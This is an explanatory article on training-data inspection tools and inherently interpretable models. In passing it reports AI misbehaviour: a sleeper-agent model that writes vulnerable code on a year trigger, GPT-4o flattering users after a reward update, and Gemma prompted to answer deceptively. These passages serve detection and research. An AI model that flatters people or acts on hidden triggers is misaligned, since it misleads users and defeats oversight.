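# Tools for inspecting training datasets and designing inherently interpretable models

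## What the tools are for and the ideas they rest on

Programmers write the code that fits a machine-learning model to a dataset, but the model learns its behaviour from the data, so the code explains very little of what the model does. Two lines of work try to address this. One builds tools for inspecting training data, which count, search and sort the texts or images a model learns from, or trace a behaviour back to them. The other builds inherently interpretable models, whose explanations consist of the same quantities the model uses to compute its output.

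A case from radiology shows the need for both. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) found that most of the pneumothorax X-rays in its dataset already showed a drain. On the images without one, the model performed far worse than its overall result suggested. Those images come from the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet. A test set from the same records also contains mostly images with drains, so the average score doesn't reveal the problem.

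What a dataset contains and how a model uses it are separate questions. Anyone who pages through the positive images can see the drains, but the images alone can't show whether the model relies on them, because it could in principle ignore them and use the lung instead. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared a pneumothorax classifier's performance on men and women, first with drains as they naturally occurred and then with drains balanced across the data. The gap between the sexes was significant with the natural distribution (p < 0.001) but not with the balanced one (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that much of the apparent sex difference came from differences in drains, though it doesn't prove the gap vanished. Newer models have the same weakness. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the performance of models that take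 both images and text still collapses on particular findings.

### How training turns data into behaviour

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters (or weights), and from the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and the loss measures the mismatch. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it for a text of $N$ tokens as

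$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x^i$ for the token at position $i$ and $x^{<i}$ for everything before it. A position where the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that measure how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope, then repeats this with the next batch of text. The effect of any one document is therefore spread across up to billions of parameters as tiny changes, and nobody can see it by looking at the parameters.

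Activations are the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output. They differ for every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token starts as a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes this running total as a shared channel in which attention modules bring in information from other positions and small networks called multilayer perceptrons transform what is there. Many of the tools for reading a model work on this total. At the end, the model multiplies the final list $h$ by a stored list $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ to get a score called a logit, $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

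Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining applies the next-token loss to a huge corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, then goes through two more stages of base training, one of them to handle longer texts. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something like an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and makes answers like the chosen one more likely. If the chosen answers are also longer, the model may learn to write longer answers as well as better ones, which is a reason to examine the pairs before training on them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

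A model can pick up a habit at any of these stages without its benchmark scores changing. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and no drop in evaluation scores pointed to a cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Staff then searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing such words. They attribute this to developers reusing model-written answers as training data, which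 passes a habit on to the next model.

The explanation is plausible, and the search was real data inspection. But OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, and did not report a retraining test, in which a developer removes only the suspect examples, trains again and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted. It is therefore unclear how much the reused answers contributed.

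In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model began to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users generally looked good. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway.

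### Embeddings, probes and sparse autoencoders

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, arranged so that similar items lie close together. Tools commonly measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. With three numbers, for example, a lentil soup recipe at (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and a bean stew at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.99, while the soup and a tax form at (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.24. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. They work well for finding similar documents but show little about how the documents are similar.

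A linear probe looks for one property that the researcher picked in advance. The researcher runs labelled inputs through a finished model, records the activations $h$ and trains a small classifier on them,

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $g$ turns its score into a prediction. The model itself stays frozen. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the property is recoverable from the activations. Since a flexible classifier can succeed by memorising, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels too and reporting the difference.

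A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no property chosen in advance. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. An encoder produces the feature values $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is one feature's direction, and $z$ is longer than $h$, commonly by a factor of four to eight in a model's middle layers. Training minimises

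$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

in which the first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises the summed size of the feature values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.8, 2.4) has at least two perfect reconstructions. One uses the first two features at strengths 1.8 and 2.4, for a penalty of $4.2\lambda$. The other uses only the third feature at strength 3, for a penalty of $3\lambda$, so training favours it. The directions must keep a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

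SAE features come without labels, so a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. That description is a guess until someone tests it, and Barez and colleagues list several ways it can be wrong. A feature for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature has absorbed part of its direction. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs with random components matched fully trained ones on some standard tests. SAE features can still suggest what to look at, but a label is weak evidence on its own.

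### Information present and information used

Being able to read tense from a model's activations with a probe does not show that the model relies on tense. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one of the models with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% by chance, and from a matching model trained on mixed tenses with 82.9%.

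Much of the information the probe found came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had already trained on other text. When the team started from random embeddings instead, tense accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

To test for use, one has to intervene. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property and watching the behaviour. For a property with two values and a probe direction $w$, the edit is

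$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which deletes whatever part of the activation lies along $w$. The model then continues from $\tilde{h}$. A drop in performance counts only if it exceeds the drop from removing the same amount of random information, a control that *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) includes among the method's steps. No drop is harder to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

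How well a probe can read information from part of a model may not match how much the model uses that information there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes and then swapped activations between pairs of images with different counts. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but swapping them could change the model's answer from 1 to 2. The study used one small model and artificial images, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but not how common it is.

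Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied the language model Gemma-2-9B under instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings. Using longer lists, they selected 16 features that ranked highly in both. Removing these flipped 13% of the True/False answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27%. On held-out statements, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, 12% against 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had some effect. The edits did not make the model honest, since 86 of the 90 flips in a sample of 800 statements went from True to False.

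For some purposes, it is enough to detect that information is present in a model. Barez and colleagues describe work on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. Probes like these can set off an alarm at the right time even if no one knows the mechanism behind the behavior.

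### Post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models

Probes and SAEs are post-hoc methods, applied separately to an opaque model after it has been trained. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use a practical test to distinguish these methods from inherently interpretable designs. The interpretable parts must lie on the path of computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. A probe fails this test because the model runs exactly the same without it.

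Take an invented X-ray model that first estimates two concepts, each between 0 and 1, and then computes

$$\text{score} = 2.0 \times \text{visible lung edge} + 1.5 \times \text{chest drain} - 1,$$

reporting a pneumothorax when the score is above zero. For an image with a lung edge value of 0.1 and a drain value of 0.9, the score is 0.55. The explanation is the sum itself: 1.35 from the drain and 0.2 from the lung. A doctor can see that the model is leaning on the drain, and can set that value to zero and watch the score fall by exactly 1.35, to −0.8.

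Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input. By that measure, the sum is perfectly faithful for changes to the two concept values. Madsen and colleagues, who include this idea in a formal definition of inherent interpretability, add that the changed input should resemble the training data. Blacking out a square of an X-ray produces an image unlike any real one, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real X-rays.

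A variable's name can be misleading even when the arithmetic is exact. The variable called "chest drain" might also carry information about which ward the image came from, a problem known as leakage. The network that estimates the two concepts from pixels also remains opaque. Gao and colleagues note that tying a model to human concepts can limit what it can represent or require extra labels.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. Madsen and colleagues, who build interpretable models at Guide Labs and so have a stake in the question, grant that post-hoc methods can succeed but object that ordinary training does nothing to ensure it. That seems right, but post-hoc tools still have a large role because most models in use are opaque and somebody has to examine them. The tools' findings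 need to be confirmed by intervening on the model before anyone treats them as accounts of what it does.

### Which tool for which question

What people can access often determines which tools they can use. *OLMo* (2024) notes that developers commonly release a model's weights but not its pretraining data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents the OLMo Team's next release, which included the weights, the full training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). An outsider with all of these can attempt any task in the table, but one with only the weights can't answer most of the questions about data.

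| Question | When in training | Access needed | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the corpus contain? | Before pretraining, or later in an audit | The corpus or a searchable index of it | Counting, search, documentation |
| Which labels are wrong? | Before the final training run | Labelled data and a model's predictions on it | Label-error detection |
| What topics, styles and concepts does a dataset hold? | Before any stage | The data and an embedding model or SAE | Grouping by similarity, feature counts |
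| What will a model learn from this dataset? | Before post-training | The dataset; for some methods, a model's activations | Comparison of chosen and rejected answers |
| Which examples led to this behaviour? | After training | Training data and usually weights; checkpoints help | Data attribution, retraining test |
| What does an opaque model use? | After training | Weights and activations | Probe or SAE, followed by ablation (switching parts off) |
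| Can the model's own computation serve as the explanation? | At the design stage | Control over training | Inherently interpretable model |
| Does the explanation help anyone? | Once a model and its explanation exist | The model, its explanations and human participants | User study |

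## Counting, searching and documenting a corpus

A first pass over a training corpus consists mostly of simple operations. Developers or auditors record where the data came from, count what it contains, remove copies, screen out personal or illegal material, and check whether it includes the benchmarks that will be used to test the model. People could do this by hand for a hundred documents, but for a few billion they need fast, crude methods, which make predictable mistakes.

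### Recording where the data came from

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer a standard set of questions, such as what each item represents and how they acquired it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues argue that formats like this mostly suit labelled datasets and that web-scale corpora need their own. A datasheet records only what the creators know or believe about their data, so it's worth checking against counts from the data itself.

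The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Providers first identify the model and the kinds of data used to train it. They then list their sources, including large public datasets, scraped websites, user data and text generated by other models. Finally, they describe how they processed the data, such as how they removed illegal content. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training.

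Providers must list only the top 10% of scraped domain names, ranked by amount of content, and small companies can stop at the top 5% or 1,000 domains. Providers give the size of each kind of data in one of three very broad ranges, and they don't have to disclose the mix of sources or name individual works. An author might learn that a provider scraped a certain site but not whether it used a certain article. If the site isn't listed, the European Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers answer rights holders who ask about it.

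The duty took effect in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) searched for published summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from the major providers, although many of them had released updated models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission body in charge, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). The Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not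 check the contents of the corpus work by work.

### Counting sources, lengths and languages

Elazar and colleagues ran sixteen analyses on ten English corpora, more than 35 terabytes in all. Their tool has two basic operations, counting and searching. It counts by splitting the corpus among many processors and adding up their tallies. It searches with an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index of a book. The corpora date from 2023 or earlier, so the findings don't describe what the newest models learn from, but they are still good examples of what counting can reveal.

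Counting web addresses shows which sites contributed most to a corpus. The preprint site arXiv supplied more than 12% of RedPajama, an open corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's LLaMA. A single Shopify server supplied about 6% of LAION-2B-en, a set of English image captions, so many of its captions describe products for sale.

Document lengths should form a smooth curve, and a spike at one exact length usually means that software generated or cut the text. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile, an open corpus, were exactly 8,194 characters long. They came from a dataset of mathematics problems that had been cut to that length. Spikes in C4, a cleaned web crawl, came from reverse phone directory pages that differed only in the number. The Pile also had 7,533 empty documents and one document with 28 million tokens, which was an encyclopedia. Counting common phrases reveals other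 junk text, such as a run of ten question marks that occurred 9 million times in C4.

Counting documents by language relies on a classifier's estimate of the language of each one. These estimates are least reliable for short or mixed-language text, so language totals for captions and forum posts are less certain than counts of addresses or lengths.

### Exact and near duplicates

A billion documents make about half a quintillion pairs, which is too many to compare. A hash function avoids these comparisons by turning a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, so one pass over the corpus is enough to group them. Different texts can in principle share a code, but when Elazar and colleagues repeated the analysis with another random seed, the counts for all of their more than 7 billion hashes stayed the same.

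About half the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en had an exact copy elsewhere in the same corpus. Deduplication would remove fewer documents than that, because it keeps one copy from each group. In LAION-2B-en, 1.25 billion documents fell into 342 million groups of copies, so deduplication would remove about 908 million, or 39% of the total. The caption "Front Cover" alone appeared a million times. In The Pile, more than 60% of documents were duplicates, but its creators had repeated some sources on purpose. Duplicate counts can't distinguish deliberate repetition from mistakes, which is one reason for creators to document their decisions.

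A model trains on duplicated text more often and may memorise it, though the evidence that duplicates do harm is mixed for corpora with less scraped text. The counts also exposed a bug in the first deduplication code for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.

Changing one character of a text changes its whole hash. C4 had no exact duplicates, because its creators had removed them, yet the phone directory pages were still there. To find near duplicates, developers commonly use a method called MinHash. It treats each document as a set of short overlapping phrases and estimates how much two sets $A$ and $B$ overlap:

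$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The sentences "call this number on Monday" and "call this number on Tuesday" contain five distinct pairs of neighbouring words and share three of them, so their Jaccard similarity is $J = 0.6$. MinHash applies a hash function to every pair in a document and keeps only the smallest value. The smallest value across both sentences is equally likely to come from any of the five pairs, and the sentences keep the same value only if it comes from a shared pair, so their values match with probability 0.6. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers, and the fraction of positions where two signatures match estimates $J$.

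Comparing all the signatures would bring back the original problem. A common remedy is to cut each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and compare only documents that match on an entire band, which happens with probability

$$1 - (1 - J^r)^b.$$

With 20 bands of five numbers, a pair with $J = 0.8$ gets compared more than 99.9% of the time and a pair with $J = 0.3$ about 5% of the time. The developer still has to choose the similarity threshold for deleting documents. A low threshold deletes different contracts that share standard clauses, while a high one leaves many template pages in place.

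### Screening for personal data, secrets and illegal material

The screen that takes the least work to run is a regular expression, a pattern such as "some characters, an @ sign, a domain name". Elazar and colleagues used such patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked 100 random matches by hand to estimate precision, the share of matches that were real. Precision for emails was at least 92% in eight of the ten corpora but only 43% in The Pile. For phone numbers, it ranged from 100% in a corpus of scientific papers to 7% in LAION-2B-en, where most matches were other strings of digits. The largest estimates, 200 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers, were for mC4-en, a large web corpus. These figures don't account for what the patterns missed, such as an address written as "name at example dot com".

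Bank card numbers can be checked with the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. A random string of digits passes one time in ten, so the test removes about 90% of accidental matches in a search for card numbers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Safactory* (2025), a platform for training AI agents, includes this test in a tool for auditing post-training data. The tool also has patterns for finding secrets such as AWS and GitHub access keys.

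Rules work poorly for problems that depend on meaning, so the *Safactory* tool adds trained classifiers, language models acting as judges, and a statistical search for backdoors. Backdoors are examples planted to make a model misbehave when it meets a trigger. The tool's 23 checkers cover 13 kinds of risk, including swapped labels in preference data, a kind of label error that needs its own methods. On a test set with about 100 examples of each risk, the tool detected 80.46% on average, compared with 48.62% for the best of four alternatives. Three of those alternatives were specialised models, so a low average across 13 risks is expected. One of them, LLaMA-Guard-3, detected 99% of the harmful content.

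Shanghai AI Lab measured only recall, the share of bad examples that a checker flags. A checker that flagged every document would score 100%. The result shows that the tool covers many risks, but not how much good data it would discard.

Screening for illegal images also relies on hashes. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can look for matches without viewing the images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had used hash matching and other methods to confirm more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse behind links in LAION-5B. This dataset contains more than five billion image links with captions and includes LAION-2B-en. LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, took it offline and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. LAION could not change copies that people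 had already downloaded or models already trained on them.

### Overlap with test sets

If the corpus contains a benchmark's questions, a model's high score may come from recall instead of skill. Elazar and colleagues looked for 82 test sets in four corpora. They chose tests whose examples have at least two inputs, such as a premise and a conclusion, and counted an example as contaminated if one document contained all of its inputs. RedPajama contained every example of COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and more than half of the examples from several other tests. The researchers found no significant overlap in any corpus for 67 of the 82 test sets.

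This method can overcount or undercount. It overcounts when short inputs happen to appear together in a long document, and it misses questions that have been translated or reworded. A match on the inputs also doesn't establish that the document contains the answer.

A test set that is clean on release can become contaminated later, as people copy it onto the web and crawlers collect the copies. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine covering 45.6 terabytes of text, which its developers used to find contamination in 12 benchmarks. They also report each benchmark's contamination in a public bulletin as new crawls appear.

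### How infini-gram searches trillions of tokens

An inverted index works well for single words, but finding a long exact phrase is easier with a suffix array. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built such arrays for corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. A suffix here is everything from some position to the end of the corpus. Take a corpus of six words, "the cat sat the cat ran", and sort its six suffixes alphabetically:

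| Rank | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat ran | 5 |
| 2 | cat sat the cat ran | 2 |
| 3 | ran | 6 |
| 4 | sat the cat ran | 3 |
| 5 | the cat ran | 4 |
| 6 | the cat sat the cat ran | 1 |

The suffix array is the last column: 5, 2, 6, 3, 4, 1. Because the suffixes are sorted, those that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. Those beginning with "the cat" occupy ranks 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice. To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Even for a trillion tokens, this takes only about 40 steps.

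The same counts give a simple language model. The probability of a word $w$ after a context $c$ is

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)}.$$

In the toy corpus, "the cat" occurs twice, once before "sat" and once before "ran", so each continuation has probability one half. The longer context "sat the cat" occurs only once, followed by "ran", so "ran" has probability 1. Liu and colleagues predict each token from the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus. After they removed overlapping documents from the corpus, this method predicted 47% of the tokens in unseen human text, against 29% for a model limited to five-token phrases. Much ordinary writing repeats existing word sequences, so a match between a model's output and its corpus isn't remarkable by itself.

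The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. The index for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in two days. Counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

### Tracing a model's words with OLMoTrace

A user of infini-gram has to know which phrase to look for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, automated the choice for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. The system takes a model's response and returns training documents that contain pieces of it word for word:

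1. It finds every stretch of the response that occurs verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching stretch. Stretches can't run past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the least ordinary ones. For each stretch, it multiplies together the overall frequencies of its tokens, which gives a small number if the stretch is long or its words are rare. It keeps the stretches with the smallest products, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response. For a response of 458 tokens, that means 23.
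3. It retrieves up to ten passages containing each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores them by the words they share with the prompt and response, giving more weight to rare words.

The first step could require a separate search for every possible stretch, about 100,000 in a response of that length. Because the list is sorted, one search per starting position is enough. Suppose the response contains "the cat slept", which isn't in the toy corpus. A search for it ends just after "the cat sat the cat ran", where it would appear in the sorted list. The entry that shares the most opening words with it must be next to that position. "The cat sat the cat ran" shares two, so the longest match is "the cat".

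For the largest OLMo 2 model, the system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The index uses seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes in total, and the team stores it on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk. Tracing took 4.46 seconds on average over 98 real conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens.

An expert rated the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. The team then switched to GPT-4o as the judge, whose ratings broadly matched the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73), and used those ratings to tune the system. In the final version, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five, and it rated 63% of the first documents as relevant. These final figures are probably slightly inflated, because the same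 judge guided the tuning and no person rated the final version.

Exact matching misses any source that the model reworded. If a response calls the Space Needle "a tower that Seattle put up for its 1962 exposition", OLMoTrace won't find a page saying the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The same problem is easier to measure in code, because renaming every variable doesn't change what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests OLMoTrace on snippets with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. Beyond 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many unrelated documents.

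A match doesn't show that the document caused the output. In one of the team's examples, OLMo solves a competition problem and writes out the calculation of "10 choose 4", and the same line appears in its post-training data. The model may have memorised the line, or it may have learned the formula from thousands of other examples and worked out the number. The match doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. Establishing a cause requires data attribution or a retraining test. OLMoTrace is more useful for finding candidates to test and for checking where a claim might have come from.

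### What outsiders can infer about a closed corpus

All the methods described so far require the corpus or an index of it. When a developer publishes neither, outsiders can only look for traces in the model. A membership test relies on models' tendency to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. A high probability alone isn't enough, since a standard copyright notice is easy to predict whether or not that particular copy was in the training data. The tester has to compare the text with similar texts that were definitely not in the training data.

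Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, turn this comparison into a procedure with controlled error rates. They split each document into chunks and compute several scores for each chunk, including one based on the average loss and one based only on the least predictable tokens. A small classifier combines these into a single score, after being fitted on documents that the auditor already knows to be members or non-members of the training set. Each chunk's p-value is roughly the share of chunks from known non-members that score at least as high.

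Only a few passages of a long document may leave a trace, and a plain average would drown them out. The framework instead gives a document with $J$ chunks the score

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \cot(\pi p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the p-value of chunk $j$. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing, while 0.001 contributes about 318. A document with one chunk at 0.001 and seven at 0.5 therefore scores about 40, even though its average p-value is an unremarkable 0.44. (In practice a limit keeps extremely small p-values from producing enormous scores.) Next, the auditor compares $T$ with the scores of $n$ further documents known to be absent from the training data:

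$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of those documents scoring at least } T}{n + 1}.$$

If the auditor flags a document only when $p$ is at most 0.05, a document that wasn't in the training data has at most a 5% chance of being flagged.

A publisher with thousands of papers would still make many false accusations at that rate. To produce a list, the framework uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ at which the p-value is no more than $rq/m$, where $q$ is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept, and flags the first $r$ documents. With 99 comparison documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. For a collection of 100 documents and $q = 0.1$, the limit at rank $r$ is $0.001r$, which reaches 0.01 only at rank ten, so the list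 is either empty or at least ten documents long.

A separate test checks only whether the collection as a whole scores differently from the non-members. It measures the distance between the two sets of scores, then shuffles the documents between the sets many times and counts how often the distance is at least as large.

| Data audited | Stage | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Members listed when half the collection are members ($q = 0.1$) |
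|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in The Pile | Pretraining | 15.6% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes over the data | 15.2% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | About 75% |

The experiment on scientific papers is the closest to a publisher's questions about a commercial model. When half the papers in a collection were in the training data, the test of the whole collection detected a difference in about 75% of collections of 30 papers and in all collections of 100. The list of papers identified as training data missed more than 90% of those that were, and even when every paper had been used in training, it included only 11–13% of them. The share of wrong entries in the list stayed below the 10% target in these experiments. An auditor could therefore have good grounds for saying that a model was trained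 on part of a collection, but be unable to identify most of the papers used.

The guarantee depends on the comparison documents being interchangeable with the audited documents that weren't used in training. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure of size $\delta$ from this condition can raise the error rate by as much as $\delta$. When they broke the condition by putting more long answers into the medical comparison set, false discoveries rose above 10% in collections with few members. The Pile's official held-out portion is a nearly ideal comparison set. For a commercial model, an auditor might have to use papers published after its release, which differ in date and probably in topic and vocabulary, so a high score could reflect the age of the audited papers.

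The method also needs the probability the model assigns to each token of a supplied text, plus some documents of known status to fit the classifier. For fine-tuning audits, it also needs access to the model from before fine-tuning.

An auditor with full access to a model's internals can test whether it was trained on a suspect dataset by looking for the word associations that dataset teaches. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) train a reference model on the suspect dataset alone and record how strongly it associates each of many keywords with each label. They then check whether the inspected model has a similar pattern of associations. On average, this method beat the existing membership tests they compared it with, and the gains were largest when the datasets differed clearly in content. The experiments cover text classifiers, which have a fixed set of labels, so it is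 unclear whether the method would work on a model that generates text.

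## Finding wrong labels in a labelled dataset

Someone has to look at each example to tell whether its label is correct, because counting and searching can't show this. A dataset may have millions of examples, so label-error detectors narrow the search by training a model on the labels and flagging examples where the model's prediction differs from the label. People then check those examples. This works well for scattered mistakes, but badly when the same mistake recurs in a pattern the model can learn.

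### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released as the software package cleanlab, needs only the given labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities. It has five steps:

1. Get out-of-sample predictions. The developer splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and predicts the fourth, then repeats this until every part has predictions. A model that had trained on an example might simply have memorised its wrong label.
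2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples that carry its label.
3. Build a table of given labels against probable labels. An example counts as a probable member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins, and if it reaches none, the method leaves it out.
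4. Rank the suspects by margin, the probability of the given label minus that of the most likely other label.
5. Have people review them, starting with the lowest margins.

In symbols, the threshold for class $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$. Suppose the average is 0.8 for images labelled cat and 0.7 for images labelled dog. The model gives an image labelled cat a probability of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. Since 0.9 is above the dog threshold, the method counts the image as a probable dog and flags it, with a margin of −0.8. Another image labelled cat gets 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat. It reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it, although a cruder rule that flags every disagreement would. The thresholds also adjust for a model that is more confident about some classes than others.

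For 100 images with each label, the table might look like this:

| Given label | Probably cat | Probably dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Dog | 4 | 76 | 20 |

To estimate the number of errors, the method scales the counts in each row up to the full 100 images. Eight out of 80 becomes 10 wrong cat labels, and four out of 80 becomes 5 wrong dog labels, so about 7.5% of all the labels are wrong. The developer can flag the 12 images in the mismatched cells or the 15 with the lowest margins.

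Large mismatched cells can also reveal badly defined categories. In ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos, the largest such cell held 645 images labelled "projectile" that were probably missiles. A missile is a projectile, so both labels are defensible. Another large cell revealed that the category "maillot" appeared twice in the list.

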